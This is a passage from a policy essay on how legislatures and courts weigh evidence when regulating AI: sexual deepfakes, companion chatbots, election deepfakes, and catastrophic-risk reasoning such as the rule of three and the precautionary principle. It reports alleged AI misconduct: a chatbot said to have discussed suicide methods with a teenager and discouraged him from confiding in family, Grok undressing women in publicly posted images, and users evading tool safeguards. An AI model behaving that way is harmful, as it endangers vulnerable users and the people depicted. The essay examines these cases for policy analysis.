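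Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with two votes against in the House, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, nineteen months after the Texas and New Jersey cases. The Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that took effect in May 2026. It does not punish people who make an image and keep it, or who supply the tool. The Act leaves enforcement to prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, although Curl and Rozenshtein write that it lets victims sue.

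Critics focused on the removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the new crime but warned that people could use false complaints to get lawful material removed. Civil liberties groups added that a platform with 48 hours to decide would usually delete material before checking the complaint. Congress had good evidence that victims needed faster removal, but much less about how often people would abuse the procedure.

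### Grok and the tools that undress people

In January 2026, X users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so researchers could count them. Those counts measured how often this happened far better than any survey of schoolchildren.

In 2025 the British Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but ministers had not brought the offence into force when the Grok scandal broke. They did so within weeks, and in April Parliament made it a crime to supply tools for producing fake nudes. The Grok images therefore prompted ministers to bring the creation offence into force, but they were not the evidence for it, since Parliament had accepted the case the year before. In the European Union, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The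 European Parliament and national governments both backed banning undressing tools under the EU's AI Act.

Minnesota went further than Congress by regulating the tools. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph did not. The state said it was responding to a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like Grok Imagine, the image tool from Elon Musk's xAI.

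xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech and that its tool already has "rigorous protections" against such images. It has also sued users who, it says, evaded those protections. In September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law while the case continues. He ruled that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to ask. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he had no hesitation in finding that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold anyway. The order does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Still, a harm with many known victims did not protect a law from an early injunction once the law reached the companies that make general-purpose tools.

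### Companion chatbots

The evidence about companion chatbots began with a few deaths. In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after talking with a chatbot about climate change for weeks. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after talking intensely for months with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

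These cases are unusually well documented because the conversations survive. A lawyer can show what the chatbot wrote on the last night of a boy's life, while most of the harms blamed on social media can't be documented so closely. But the logs aren't enough to tell whether he would have died without the chatbot. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, found in a 2025 survey that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. With so many users, a handful of deaths cannot show that the product raises the suicide rate.

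Controlled research has not settled whether chatbots make people lonelier. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but because the researchers had not assigned the amount of time, the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier on average.

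By contrast, experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The benefit was about the same as from talking to another person and greater than from watching videos. But the experiments measured mood over days, mostly among adults who were not in crisis. Neither body of work tested how a chatbot affects a suicidal 14-year-old, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign one to a chatbot that might encourage suicide.

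Research on what chatbots do is more useful to a legislator. In 2025 researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, asked three leading chatbots thirty questions about suicide, repeating each question a hundred times per chatbot. The chatbots generally handled the most and least dangerous questions as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between. Such a test can show that a product has a fault, though not how many people the fault has injured.

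New York legislated first, in May 2025, with a law requiring AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243 followed in October 2025, twenty months after Setzer's death and a year after his mother's lawsuit. It requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- keep a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and publish it;
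- remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the stricter bill could amount to a total ban on minors using the products. Both bills rested on the same deaths and surveys. The governor thought this evidence justified protocols, reminders and reports, but not taking a product away from nearly every teenager in the state. His decision fits the principle that stricter rules need stronger evidence, though the parents who wanted the stricter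 bill could reply that a child's suicide is irreversible.

The families could already sue under existing law, though the process was slow. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Character.AI and its licensing partner Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so the courts never decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

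### Election deepfakes

State legislators began to act on election deepfakes before any major American case. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate, and California passed its own law the same year. The best-known fake of that period, a video in which the politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words, was made without AI by slowing down the footage. Over half of the states now require disclaimers on deceptive AI-made campaign media or ban its distribution, according to Curl and Rozenshtein.

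The strongest American case came in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission was able to respond without a deepfake statute. It ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls covered AI-made voices, and fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising the caller's number. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The acquittal may show a gap in the law, or only that the jurors did not think he had committed those crimes.

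Curl and Rozenshtein recount that Donald Trump's 2024 campaign openly spread AI-made images of Kamala Harris at a communist rally and of the singer Taylor Swift as his supporter. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 58 per cent of American adults expected AI to increase the spread of false information in the coming election.

Research has found little effect from political deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. Half had no deceptive purpose, and for most of the others, a deceiver could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no sign that such material had measurably changed the results of the elections it studied that year. Political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher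 Lucas and Kevin Munger showed thousands of Americans a fabricated scandal about a politician, and the deepfake video deceived them no more often than the same story in text or audio.

None of these studies rules out an effect. An effect too small for researchers to detect could still decide an election with a margin of a few hundred votes, and people in a laboratory may react differently from voters who get a call just before a primary. Another worry is the "liar's dividend", in which politicians dismiss authentic recordings as fake. A ban on deepfakes does not directly address this, and publicity about deepfakes may make it worse.

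### How much proof American courts require

US courts reviewing a law that restricts speech usually ask whether it singles out speech for its content. If it does not, they apply "intermediate scrutiny", under which the law must further an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If the law does single out content, they normally apply "strict scrutiny", under which the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Narrow tailoring generally means that no less restrictive rule would work.

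Under the lighter test, Congress can act on a predicted harm if it draws reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) concerned a law that required cable companies to carry local television stations, which Congress feared would otherwise fail. The Supreme Court's lead opinion held that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce them in a direct and material way. The justices sent the case back for more evidence and upheld the law in 1997, without requiring proof that local television had collapsed.

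The stricter test gives lawmakers much less room to rely on predictions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that *Turner* allowed its legislature to predict one. The Court answered that *Turner* concerned a content-neutral law. It found that the state's studies showed only correlation and that the effects were small. Some studies measured whether children made louder noises a few minutes after playing, and one of the state's own experts had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought judges should defer to a legislature when experts disagree.

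The legal test a court applies can therefore decide the case. In 2025 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages. If judges treated a chatbot's conversation as protected speech and a safety rule as a restriction on its content, the research on loneliness would fall far short of the standard in *Brown*, but the same rule would need much less evidence if they treated the chatbot as a defective product.

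### California's two election laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and others later joined him.

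AB 2839 barred people from posting election material containing "materially deceptive" AI-made or altered media that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result. It allowed satire only with a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down on free-speech grounds on 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

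Mendez cited the New Hampshire robocalls and accepted expert testimony that political deepfakes had spread and could influence voters' behaviour and their trust in elections. He found a compelling interest in regulating them, but the law failed because of its remedy. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and it let almost anyone who received a fake sue. It also covered speech that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas defamation and fraud law usually require an actual injury. The disclaimer required for satire would "kill the joke", he wrote, and would have filled the screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos.

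California also had to show that narrower measures would fail. Mendez listed several, including a law limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote, and one that only an injured candidate could enforce. He noted that people could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The state's expert said that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for anyone to correct, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced fact-checking already in use. Because the experts disagreed and California had the burden of proof, it lost. Its strongest example, the robocalls, tried to stop people voting, so a much narrower law would have covered them.

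The strongest argument for California's deepfake laws is that an election cannot be rerun, so a candidate who wins a defamation suit a year after losing gains very little. But it is dangerous to give politicians the power to suppress falsehoods about themselves, and Newsom had attacked the Harris video weeks before signing the bills. A narrow law against false voting instructions would protect the vote without requiring judges to decide which jokes are deceptive.

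AB 2655 would have made large online platforms remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers. The law failed for a reason unrelated to evidence. Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides it because it treated platforms as publishers of what their users post. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), written for the challengers, records that he entered judgment on that ground on 20 August 2025 and declined to rule on the free-speech claims of the video platform Rumble.

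California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The challengers ask that court to uphold the result on free-speech grounds as well, and call deepfakes a "speculative problem". More evidence of harm would not have saved the law on the immunity ground, because only Congress can change Section 230. Congress was therefore able to impose the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though a court could still rule against the Act on free-speech grounds.

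### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

On 30 January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law, in a ruling quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The law banned recklessly distributing deceptive AI-made election advertisements without a disclaimer from February to the general election in every even-numbered year, with criminal penalties. Park objected that it required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm. She also found it too vague, because speakers had to guess how officials would assess that risk.

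Hawaii produced little evidence about alternatives to its ban. The legislative history did not indicate whether lawmakers had considered a less restrictive measure. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help people to recognise deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that the state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The state also conceded that defamation law already covered much of what the Act restricted, and offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate, so it failed to show a gap that the Act needed to fill.

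Montana passed a milder law in 2025. It requires a disclaimer on AI-made advertisements that aim to injure a candidate or party, or otherwise deceive voters, in the 60 days before an election. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). She barred the state from enforcing it against the former legislator and the political committee who had sued. Disclosure requirements are usually among the lighter forms of regulation, but judges may treat them as a heavy burden when they change what a political speaker has to say.

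Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes has lasted longer, partly because a state legislator challenging it waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit left the ban in force in February 2026 because of that delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X Corp. has also challenged the ban, and the state's attorney general argues that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution, as Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports. Neither dispute has required the state to prove that election deepfakes cause harm.

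Campaigns therefore entered the 2026 midterms with no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws, as Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

### Which tests mattered

| Test | Sexual deepfakes | Companion chatbots | Election deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Humiliation and lasting distress | Deaths, including of teenagers | Distorted elections, mostly feared |
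| Recurrence | 6 per cent of young people in one survey | Unknown; millions of users | 78 cases studied from 2024, half not deceptive |
| Case evidence | Many cases, clear cause | Few cases, detailed logs, disputed cause | One strong American case |
| Public reaction | Strong, in both parties | Strong, led by bereaved parents | Widespread worry, few victims |
| Gap in existing law | Removal from platforms | No specific safety duties | Small for most fakes |
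| Time to law | 19 months from school cases to federal Act | 20 months from Setzer's death to SB 243 | Texas acted before a major case; California 8 months after the robocalls |
| In court | Minnesota's ban on tools put on hold | Families' claims allowed to proceed, then settled | California and Hawaii lost; Montana partly blocked; Minnesota's ban in force |

The passage of these laws tracked public reaction more closely than any other test. All three harms alarmed people, and campaigners could tell the stories of identifiable victims such as Berry and Setzer, which surveys could not provide. How often a harm recurred mattered much less. Legislators had a usable figure only for sexual deepfakes, and Congress still took more than seven years to act after the Reddit videos of 2017. Proof of cause was not necessary either, since California passed its chatbot law without it. The gap test shaped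 what the TAKE IT DOWN Act required, but dozens of states still legislated on election deepfakes that defamation, fraud or robocall law might have covered.

Laws tended to survive in court when they passed the gap test and the rule fit the harm. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections but still struck the law down. Judges have been more receptive to laws that address a definite injury to a particular person. Several state supreme courts, including Minnesota's in 2020, have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, which suggests that a narrow ban on sharing fake ones has a good chance of being upheld. Minnesota's ban on the tools is harder to defend because it applies to the company as well as the abuser. These are only a few rulings, though, and some were decided on grounds of delay or platform immunity.

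Legislatures could collect some of the missing evidence before they vote. By one count, 31 states have set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those committees have published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports and found that they stressed benefits over risks and tended to discuss the risks briefly and without specifics. A committee that compared a proposed ban with existing law, voter education and a narrower offence would give the state's lawyers the record that Hawaii's lawyers lacked. The comparison might also persuade the legislature to choose the narrower offence.

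## What does the absence of incidents show?

A state committee on deepfakes can compare cases, but a committee on AI-assisted mass killing has none to compare. People draw opposite conclusions from that absence. Bolt (2026), in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, objects to rules based on what might happen and wants AI's practical effects to guide policy. Others say that a clean record proves nothing, but statisticians can calculate how much evidence it provides.

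### The rule of three

When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported series of operations without a single death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that this did not mean there was no risk. They recommended the statistician Hanley's "rule of three". If an event has not happened in n operations, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that its chance per operation is at most 3/n. After a hundred operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

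The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial carries a chance p of the event, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, since any higher value would make the clean record even more surprising. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is more than about 30, the result is very close to 3/n.

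Suppose a legislator treats each year of widespread AI use as one trial, and three years have passed without a catastrophe. Three trials are too few for the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the yearly chance of catastrophe, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, she would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

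Counting conversations instead of years gives her the same result. Suppose people have had 3 trillion conversations with chatbots in those three years. The rule of three then gives a maximum chance of one catastrophe per trillion conversations. At a trillion conversations a year, even that small chance would mean an average of one catastrophe a year, and the chance of at least one in any year would again be 63 per cent.

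It would be a mistake to use the 63 per cent ceiling as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts from a judgement based on all the available information and updates it with new evidence. Suppose the legislator thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of three quiet years is 73 per cent at the higher figure and 99.7 per cent at the lower one, so her confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50 to 42 per cent. After thirty quiet years it should fall to about 4 per cent. A clean record is therefore evidence against the claim that a catastrophe is likely in any given year, but it would take thousands of years to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

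### Nine safe flights

The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times. On its tenth flight, in January 1986, it broke apart 73 seconds after launch and killed all seven people on board. By the same formula, nine safe flights were consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 28 per cent per flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 91 per cent chance of nine safe flights in a row, so those flights were almost no evidence for the managers' estimate.

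The tenth flight also launched in weather about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier shuttle launch, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Even a much longer record of warm-weather launches would have provided little evidence about whether a launch near freezing was safe.

The assumption that trials are alike fits AI models even less well, because developers keep replacing them. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) describes how abilities can appear abruptly when developers build a larger model or train one for longer, and how a system may have abilities that nobody has tested for. Years of safe use of a model that could not help a novice make a weapon show little about the safety of a successor that can. Replacing a model can also reduce the risk, since newer models may have better safeguards. Many products also share the same underlying model, so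 the use of ten products may amount to one trial of a common flaw rather than ten independent trials. Researchers therefore look for other evidence, such as capability tests and near misses.

### When is a rule worth its cost?

A legislator does not need to know the exact chance of a catastrophe. She needs to know whether it is high enough to justify a particular rule. Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, e the fraction of the expected loss that the rule would remove, and C the yearly cost of the rule. Without the rule, the expected loss is pL a year. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, so the rule saves peL. It is worth having when the saving is greater than the cost:

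p > C/(eL)

Suppose a duty to test frontier models costs $100 million a year, the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and testing would cut the expected loss by 10 per cent. Then eL is $100 billion, and the duty is worth having if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. As in Feinberg's rule, a graver harm can justify legislation at a lower probability.

Three years without an incident can't show whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000. The ceiling of 63 per cent is a bad estimate of that chance, because if the legislator used it for p, the formula would justify spending $63 billion a year on the testing duty.

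The answer depends as much on e as on p, though people argue mostly about p. The table shows the yearly chance of catastrophe above which the testing duty is worth having. In the right-hand column, the duty also delays new products by a month. If users would have gained $60 billion a year from those products, the delay costs them $5 billion, which raises C to $5.1 billion.

| Cut in expected loss (e) | Duty costs $100 million | Duty also delays benefits |
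|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | Never worth having |

Two legislators who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the duty because one of them doubts that testing works. Delay may also reduce e, since the delayed models might have helped to find software flaws or develop vaccines. If the delay removes more protection than the testing adds, e is negative and the duty is not justified, however likely a catastrophe is.

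The formula also treats each danger separately. *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (American Economic Association, 2015) points out that deciding which catastrophes to avert is harder when a society faces several. Ten precautions that each cost 5 per cent of national income might each be worth having alone, but together they would take half of it. This problem hardly matters for a rule that costs $100 million, but it would matter for a long halt to AI development.

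### The value of waiting

The formula compares passing a rule now with never passing one, but lawmakers can also wait and decide later with better information. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

For example, suppose that setting up a licensing system for AI developers would cost $300 million, which could not be recovered. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real, in which case the system would prevent $800 million of harm. Setting it up now gains $100 million on average, which is $400 million in expected benefit minus the $300 million cost. But suppose a study will show within a year whether the danger is real, and that a real danger would do $100 million of harm in the meantime. A legislator who waits for the study can set up the system only if the danger is real. She then gains $400 million if it is real and spends nothing if it isn't, for an average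 gain of $200 million, so waiting is better even though setting up the system now would also be worth its cost on average.

If waiting a year would instead allow $400 million of harm, the average gain from waiting is only $50 million, so she should act now. The two choices are equally good when the harm during the wait is $300 million, the amount she would waste on a false alarm.

Waiting has option value only if new information is likely to arrive in time to change the decision, and that value also depends on which mistake is harder to undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to building on wild land. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but a government that builds can't restore the wilderness. The same reasoning supports acting early on AI models that anyone can download, because a government that delays a release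 can still allow it later, but a developer can't recall the copies once the model is out.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait, because rules are hard to undo too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect, and that governments have been bad at predicting technology. Its example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But the paper warns that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so one that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. It recommends avoiding burdensome rules for now while spending heavily on the state's ability to regulate.

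Their plan depends on a warning arriving before the catastrophe. They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on the plan, because the stakes are so high that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the money. That argument would justify nearly any programme that might help, so it is no use for choosing between them.

### The precautionary principle

People who want rules before the first disaster often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which the Rio Declaration adopted in 1992, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A legislator who accepts this can't use uncertainty as a reason to delay, but she still has to decide whether a measure is worth its cost. European courts have upheld health rules based on similar reasoning.

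The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe. For example, the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature said risky activities should not proceed when nobody fully understands their possible harm. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that the strong form also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

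Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every choice carries some risk to health or the environment, including the choice to do nothing, so the principle forbids them all. If a developer can't prove that a new model will never help someone make a biological weapon, the strong form forbids its release. But the regulator can't prove that blocking the model will cause no deaths, since it might have helped researchers find a vaccine, so the strong form forbids blocking it too.

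The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied that people use the principle sensibly when they limit it to particular situations. His "core" version, published in 2006, tells decision-makers to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when all these conditions hold:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
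- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic threats and not merely imaginable ones.

This version avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, because most decisions do not meet its conditions. A strict limit on all advanced AI would probably fail the second condition, since people care a great deal about the new medicines AI might help develop. A rule against one dangerous and rarely useful ability, such as giving detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious, comes closer to meeting all four. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his version matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a few ordinary practices from navigation match them better.

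Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein by requiring consistency. Anyone who uses the precautionary principle must decide how grave a harm has to be and how good the evidence for it, then apply the same standard to the remedy. Suppose the standard is a scientifically credible way that something could kill a million people. An unrestricted model that could help someone make a weapon might meet it, while a duty to test models clearly would not, so the principle supports the duty. A ten-year halt to all AI development is harder to defend. If its opponents can describe a credible way that missing medicines would kill a million people, the standard forbids the halt as well as supporting it. Steel's requirement keeps the principle from blocking modest rules, but people can still disagree about which dangers are credible.

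### Preparing for the worst case

Kolt also rejects strict precaution, because it ignores what people lose by not using a technology, but he thinks governments neglect rare and extreme AI harms. He calls them "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. The companies that build AI would not pay for most of the damage from such an event, and competition encourages them to release new systems quickly, so Kolt does not expect the market to prevent it. Lawmakers tend to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure. Kolt thinks compensation afterwards would be inadequate too, and gives the example of an attack on AI systems that control aviation, on the scale of 9/11 or worse, that sets off a war.

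He recommends that governments try to anticipate such harms, use several kinds of rule that are unlikely to fail together, make sure the rules still work as AI spreads, and test which rules work best. He also wants cost-benefit analysis to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, drawing on the maximin principle, which Sunstein has described as choosing "the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Sunstein considers the principle a poor guide to most public policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers.

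*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, or acting as if the probabilities are unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. If experts place the yearly chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an ambiguity-averse legislator uses 1 in 100 and passes the testing duty, because that is above its break-even point of 1 in 1,000. The other reason is risk avoidance, or giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. A legislator who counted the $1 trillion loss as ten times worse than its dollar value would pass the duty at any chance above 1 in 10,000.

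Kolt's advice is easiest to follow when one option clearly has a better worst case. Few people could describe a disaster caused by a duty to report AI incidents. The advice is much less helpful for a rule that would stop people from building powerful AI. Winter and Bullock point out that such systems might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so mass death could be the worst case with or without the rule.

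### Can anyone estimate the chance?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability. The first is past cases, such as the accidents among similar drivers that insurers use, but nothing that has happened resembles extinction by AI. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously.

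In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and trained forecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the forecasters. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good track record does not show that her estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfectly accurate except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster was better. Nobody could tell from her record whether her 1 per cent for AI extinction should have been one in a million.

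They also object on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet this standard. They prefer policies that are helpful on balance even if the danger is negligible. Such a policy has no net cost, so C in the formula is zero or less and lawmakers don't need to estimate p.

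Any rule with a net cost still requires a judgement about the danger. If a legislator accepts the figures for the testing duty and votes against it, she is acting as if the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 1,000. The American judge Richard Posner used this reasoning to infer the US government's estimate of another danger. According to the magazine Reason, he valued a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implied a yearly chance of 1 in 500,000, and he thought the real chance was much higher. But his calculation seems to assume that the research would remove the whole danger. If it removed a tenth, the implied chance would be 1 in 50,000. A vote on the testing duty likewise depends on both the chance of catastrophe (p) and how much of it testing would remove (e), so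 a legislator may vote against the duty because she doubts that testing works rather than because she is confident in AI.

How much the disputed numbers matter depends on the cost of the rule. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's medians are roughly 1 in 2,600 a year for the experts and 1 in 20,000 for the forecasters. If a rule cut the danger by 10 per cent, and eight billion lives were valued at only $1 million each, the rule would be worth about $300 billion a year on the experts' figure and about $40 billion on the forecasters'. A $100 million testing duty is easily justified either way. A restriction costing $100 billion a year is justified only if the experts are right. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor's warning has force, because they worry that when billions of lives are included in the calculation, even a small and groundless probability can seem to justify stopping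 AI development.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were certainly safe. Its example is early March 2020, when some people thought it too speculative to predict that COVID-19 would become a global pandemic. Critics could say this example was chosen with hindsight, and the paper itself mentions a fear that came to nothing, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. A stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor take other harms seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, without a precise model of those either. A commenter on their 2024 essay argued that uncertainty also undermines their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase the danger.

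In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification when a rule targets harms that have not happened, burdens companies for what others might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think limiting access to powerful models would gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would rather build resilience, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which reduces the danger wherever it comes from.

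Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his view of AI as a "normal technology" holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In its first tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and still want resilience to be central.

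The AI Futures Project agrees with much of this, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but doubts that resilience is enough if AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A hospital can use AI to defend itself against a human attacker, but the defence may fail if the hospital's own AI can't be trusted.

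## When have rules been made before the first incident?

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it had hurt anyone and without a reliable estimate of the danger. They relied on a scientific theory, on animal experiments or, in the case of recombinant DNA, on little more than the worries of the scientists doing the work.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that an ordinary gut bacterium could acquire a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, then escape from the laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. Everyone complied, as Berg and Singer (1995) recount in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, though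 some scientists thought the fears baseless.

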